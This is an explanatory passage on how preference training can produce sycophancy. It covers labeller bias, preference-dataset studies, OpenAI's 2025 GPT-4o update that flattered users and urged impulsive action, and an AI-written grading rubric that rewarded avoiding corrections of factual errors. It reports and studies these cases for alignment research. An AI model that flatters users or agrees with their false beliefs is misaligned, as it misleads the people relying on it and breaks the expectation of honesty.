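*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 written answers from the PRISM survey, which asked participants from 75 countries to describe in their own words how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49% of respondents, and no other value reached 25%. The answers averaged only 40 words and probably reflect what came to mind first, so people who didn't mention a value didn't necessarily oppose it.

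Some answers conflicted directly. About 15% of people mentioned whether a model should seem human, and 11% mentioned guardrails, the limits on what it will say or do.

| Feature | In favour | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming human | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails | 65% | 11% | 23% |

People who agreed on a value such as truthfulness could mean different things by it. Some thought a truthful model should cite expert consensus, while others wanted it to present all sides or state unpopular views. A preference pair would not record these reasons.

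These categories involve a good deal of judgment. Two researchers who coded the same sample of answers reached only moderate agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, so the survey probably misses some of the disagreement among users worldwide.

Some of the conflicts may not need a single answer for everyone. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often separated what a model should do by default from what it should do on request. One person wrote that a model "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". A policy can follow both parts of that instruction if the prompt includes the user's request, but comparing two responses to a prompt without such a request tests only the default.

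## Where people's choices differ from the behaviour wanted

Preference training can go wrong even when all the labellers want accurate answers, because they can still choose inaccurate ones.

### How a worse response wins

Suppose a medical question has two answers, a correct one worded hesitantly and a wrong one worded confidently. If 40% of labellers notice the error and reject the wrong answer, and 90% of the rest choose it for its confident tone, it wins 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of comparisons. Its fitted reward is then 0.16 higher than the correct answer's. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that writes both answers equally often, RLHF and DPO would both give the wrong answer 83% of the time. Collecting more labels would not fix this, because it would only make the 54% estimate more precise.

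Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons why a labeller might favour a response that agrees with a user's false belief. The response may feel more supportive, even to a labeller who knows the belief is false, or the labeller may share the belief. They conjecture that the effect of shared belief is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses.

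Developers often check labels by measuring how much labellers agree, but agreement can't rule out a shared mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that labellers who work under the same conditions may be biased in the same way. The wording of a question also affects people's choices. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than the equivalent death rate.

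### Sycophancy in preference data

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when accuracy or good judgment calls for something else. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features. A logistic regression on those features correctly predicted the labellers' choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

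Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

In a second test, the team wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user higher than a short correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These figures overstate the everyday problem,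 because the team had selected each agreeing response from 4,096 samples using a similar reward model.

Later studies found a weaker and more uneven bias. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

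*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement, because a model should agree with a user who is right. A language model graded how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human graders' judgments on about 92% of test items.

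| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equal | Preferred response agrees less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of the difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. The datasets diverged most when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, people preferred agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in the Helpful and Harmless dataset, but preferred disagreement by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

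In Chatbot Arena, users judge responses to their own prompts, so that result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. The overall figures don't fit it, because the largest difference is in the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which crowdworkers labelled. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train models on the data.

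A small average bias can still matter on particular prompts. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n increased, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

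Their theory also shows why counting wins isn't enough to predict the direction. Suppose ten pairs each set agreement against correction. Labellers choose agreement 55% of the time in nine of them, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is outrageous. Agreement wins nine of the ten pairs, but its average log-odds are −0.11, so the fitted reward favours correction on average.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

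On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. An earlier note, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

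User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it had much of the same bias as the new reward. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy specifically.

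OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. The case is still good evidence that users can approve in the short term of behaviour that the developer, on reflection, does not want. A thumbs-up rates one response instead of comparing two, but both kinds of feedback record immediate approval.

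### Are informed preferences the right target?

One way to deal with these failures is to keep preferences as the target but ask what people would choose if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. On this view, labellers who missed the medical error never really preferred the wrong answer, and their preference was measured badly. Developers can improve the measurement by giving labellers more time or tools for checking facts. The view appeals largely because developers don't have to decide what is good for people.

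Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept informed preferences as a partial solution, but argue that no kind of preference can be the final target for a general-purpose assistant. They make three main objections:

- Preferences can be incomplete. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may be unable to rank the two. This isn't a tie, because a slightly higher income in one country might not settle the choice. A preference pair forces a choice anyway, and a reward model turns it into a number.
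- Preferences change. People learn, adapt to their circumstances or deliberately take up a new way of life. The later preferences aren't always better informed than the earlier ones, so more information doesn't show which to follow.
- The system can influence preferences. An assistant rewarded across many conversations could gain by persuading users to make requests that are easier to satisfy.

Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, and that asking people for a preference helps to form it. They therefore want developers to govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, as well as whether the systems satisfy those preferences.

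Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms for its role. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, helps with a hard choice without pretending to know the best option, leaves room for the user's values to develop, and refuses to harm others. The people affected would negotiate these norms. Reward learning would still suit narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against comfort.

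They also argue that much preference data already works this way. Developers often ask labellers which response is more helpful or harmless. Labellers then judge the responses against a standard rather than report what they personally want, so their comparisons are evidence about that standard.

A defender of informed preferences can reply that if a norm is legitimate because people would accept it after fair discussion, it seems to rest on their informed preferences about how assistants should behave. Those preferences could include not wanting to be manipulated. People can also agree on a norm but understand it differently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a study in which people in several countries valued accessibility in educational AI, but Nigerian participants took it to mean the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation.

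Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that people often agree on rules, such as the rules of the road, without agreeing on which outcomes are best. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects to the informed view itself, because removing the effects of bias or addiction from someone's preferences requires a judgment about which influences are distorting, and that judgment has to come from outside the preferences.

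This objection seems right, and it is most serious when the assistant has helped to change what the user wants. A user who has come to want constant praise may still want it after learning every relevant fact. The two views mostly agree about factual sycophancy, however, because an informed user and a good assistant would both reject the false answer. In practice, adopting either view would change the question labellers are asked more than the training algorithm. Both RLHF and DPO can learn from labellers' answers to "Which answer would you choose after checking it?" or "Which answer would a good assistant give?"

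### Why preference data is never the only input

Even with perfect labels, a model's behaviour also depends on the reference model and on beta. Suppose that 55% of the time, labellers choose a response that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it, which implies a reward gap of 0.2. The table shows how often the trained policy would agree with the mistake.

| Reference model agrees | After training, beta = 1 | After training, beta = 0.1 |
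|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| 30% of the time | 34% | 76% |

The same preference produces rates from 1.2% to 76%. The biased reward has little to amplify when the reference model already assigns high probability to the correct facts. DPO variants without a reference model still depend on the starting model's weights.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models. In one of the three benchmarks, a user describes their beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. The table gives the share of responses that sided with the user.

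| Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had afterward on all three benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's largest rise in the table came later, during reinforcement learning.

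These results are strong evidence that sycophancy can arise without preference training, but we can learn little from them about human ratings, because people didn't label the preference pairs for any of the three models. The fine-tuning examples may also include text from models that had been trained on human preferences.

Developers make several other choices before anyone labels a pair:

- The prompts determine which situations the labels cover. If no user in the dataset states a false belief, the labels can't directly show how to respond to one.
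- The choice of responses limits what a label can teach, since both responses may accept the user's false belief.
- The instructions set the standard of judgment. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labellers to consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then combined all three in one reward.

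A model therefore never learns its behaviour from preference data alone. Behaviour can also change after training ends. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

### Constitutions and model specifications

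Some developers publish a description of the behaviour they want. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to avoid sycophancy. A document like this can include reasons, exceptions and priorities that a preference pair can't.

Written principles can replace comparisons in part of the training. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own responses using written principles, then rewrites the responses, and developers fine-tune it on the revised versions. This stage requires no comparisons between responses. A later stage still uses comparisons, but a model makes them using the principles, so the principles guide the judge. Claude 2's reward model combined AI judgments of harmlessness with human judgments of helpfulness.

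OpenAI also uses both. It says the Model Spec supplies the principles, and signals such as user ratings help teach the model how to apply them. When setting rewards, OpenAI considers several things, including agreement with the Model Spec, correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update, but the rewards pushed the model towards it. OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

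Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the text that Claude 2's reward model read before scoring a response. Best-of-n sampling produced less sycophancy with the request than without it, but still much more than with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

Instructions can also make a judge worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

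The team then trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, using one rubric that emphasised each value and another that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that emphasised the values and 36.9% with those that favoured the opposites. The first figure was higher for all 20 values, and the gap had grown during training. The researchers had picked values likely to cause the problem, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows only that some well-meant principles can reward flattery.

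Someone also has to choose the principles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to involve the public in writing a constitution for a model, and all its participants were from the United States.
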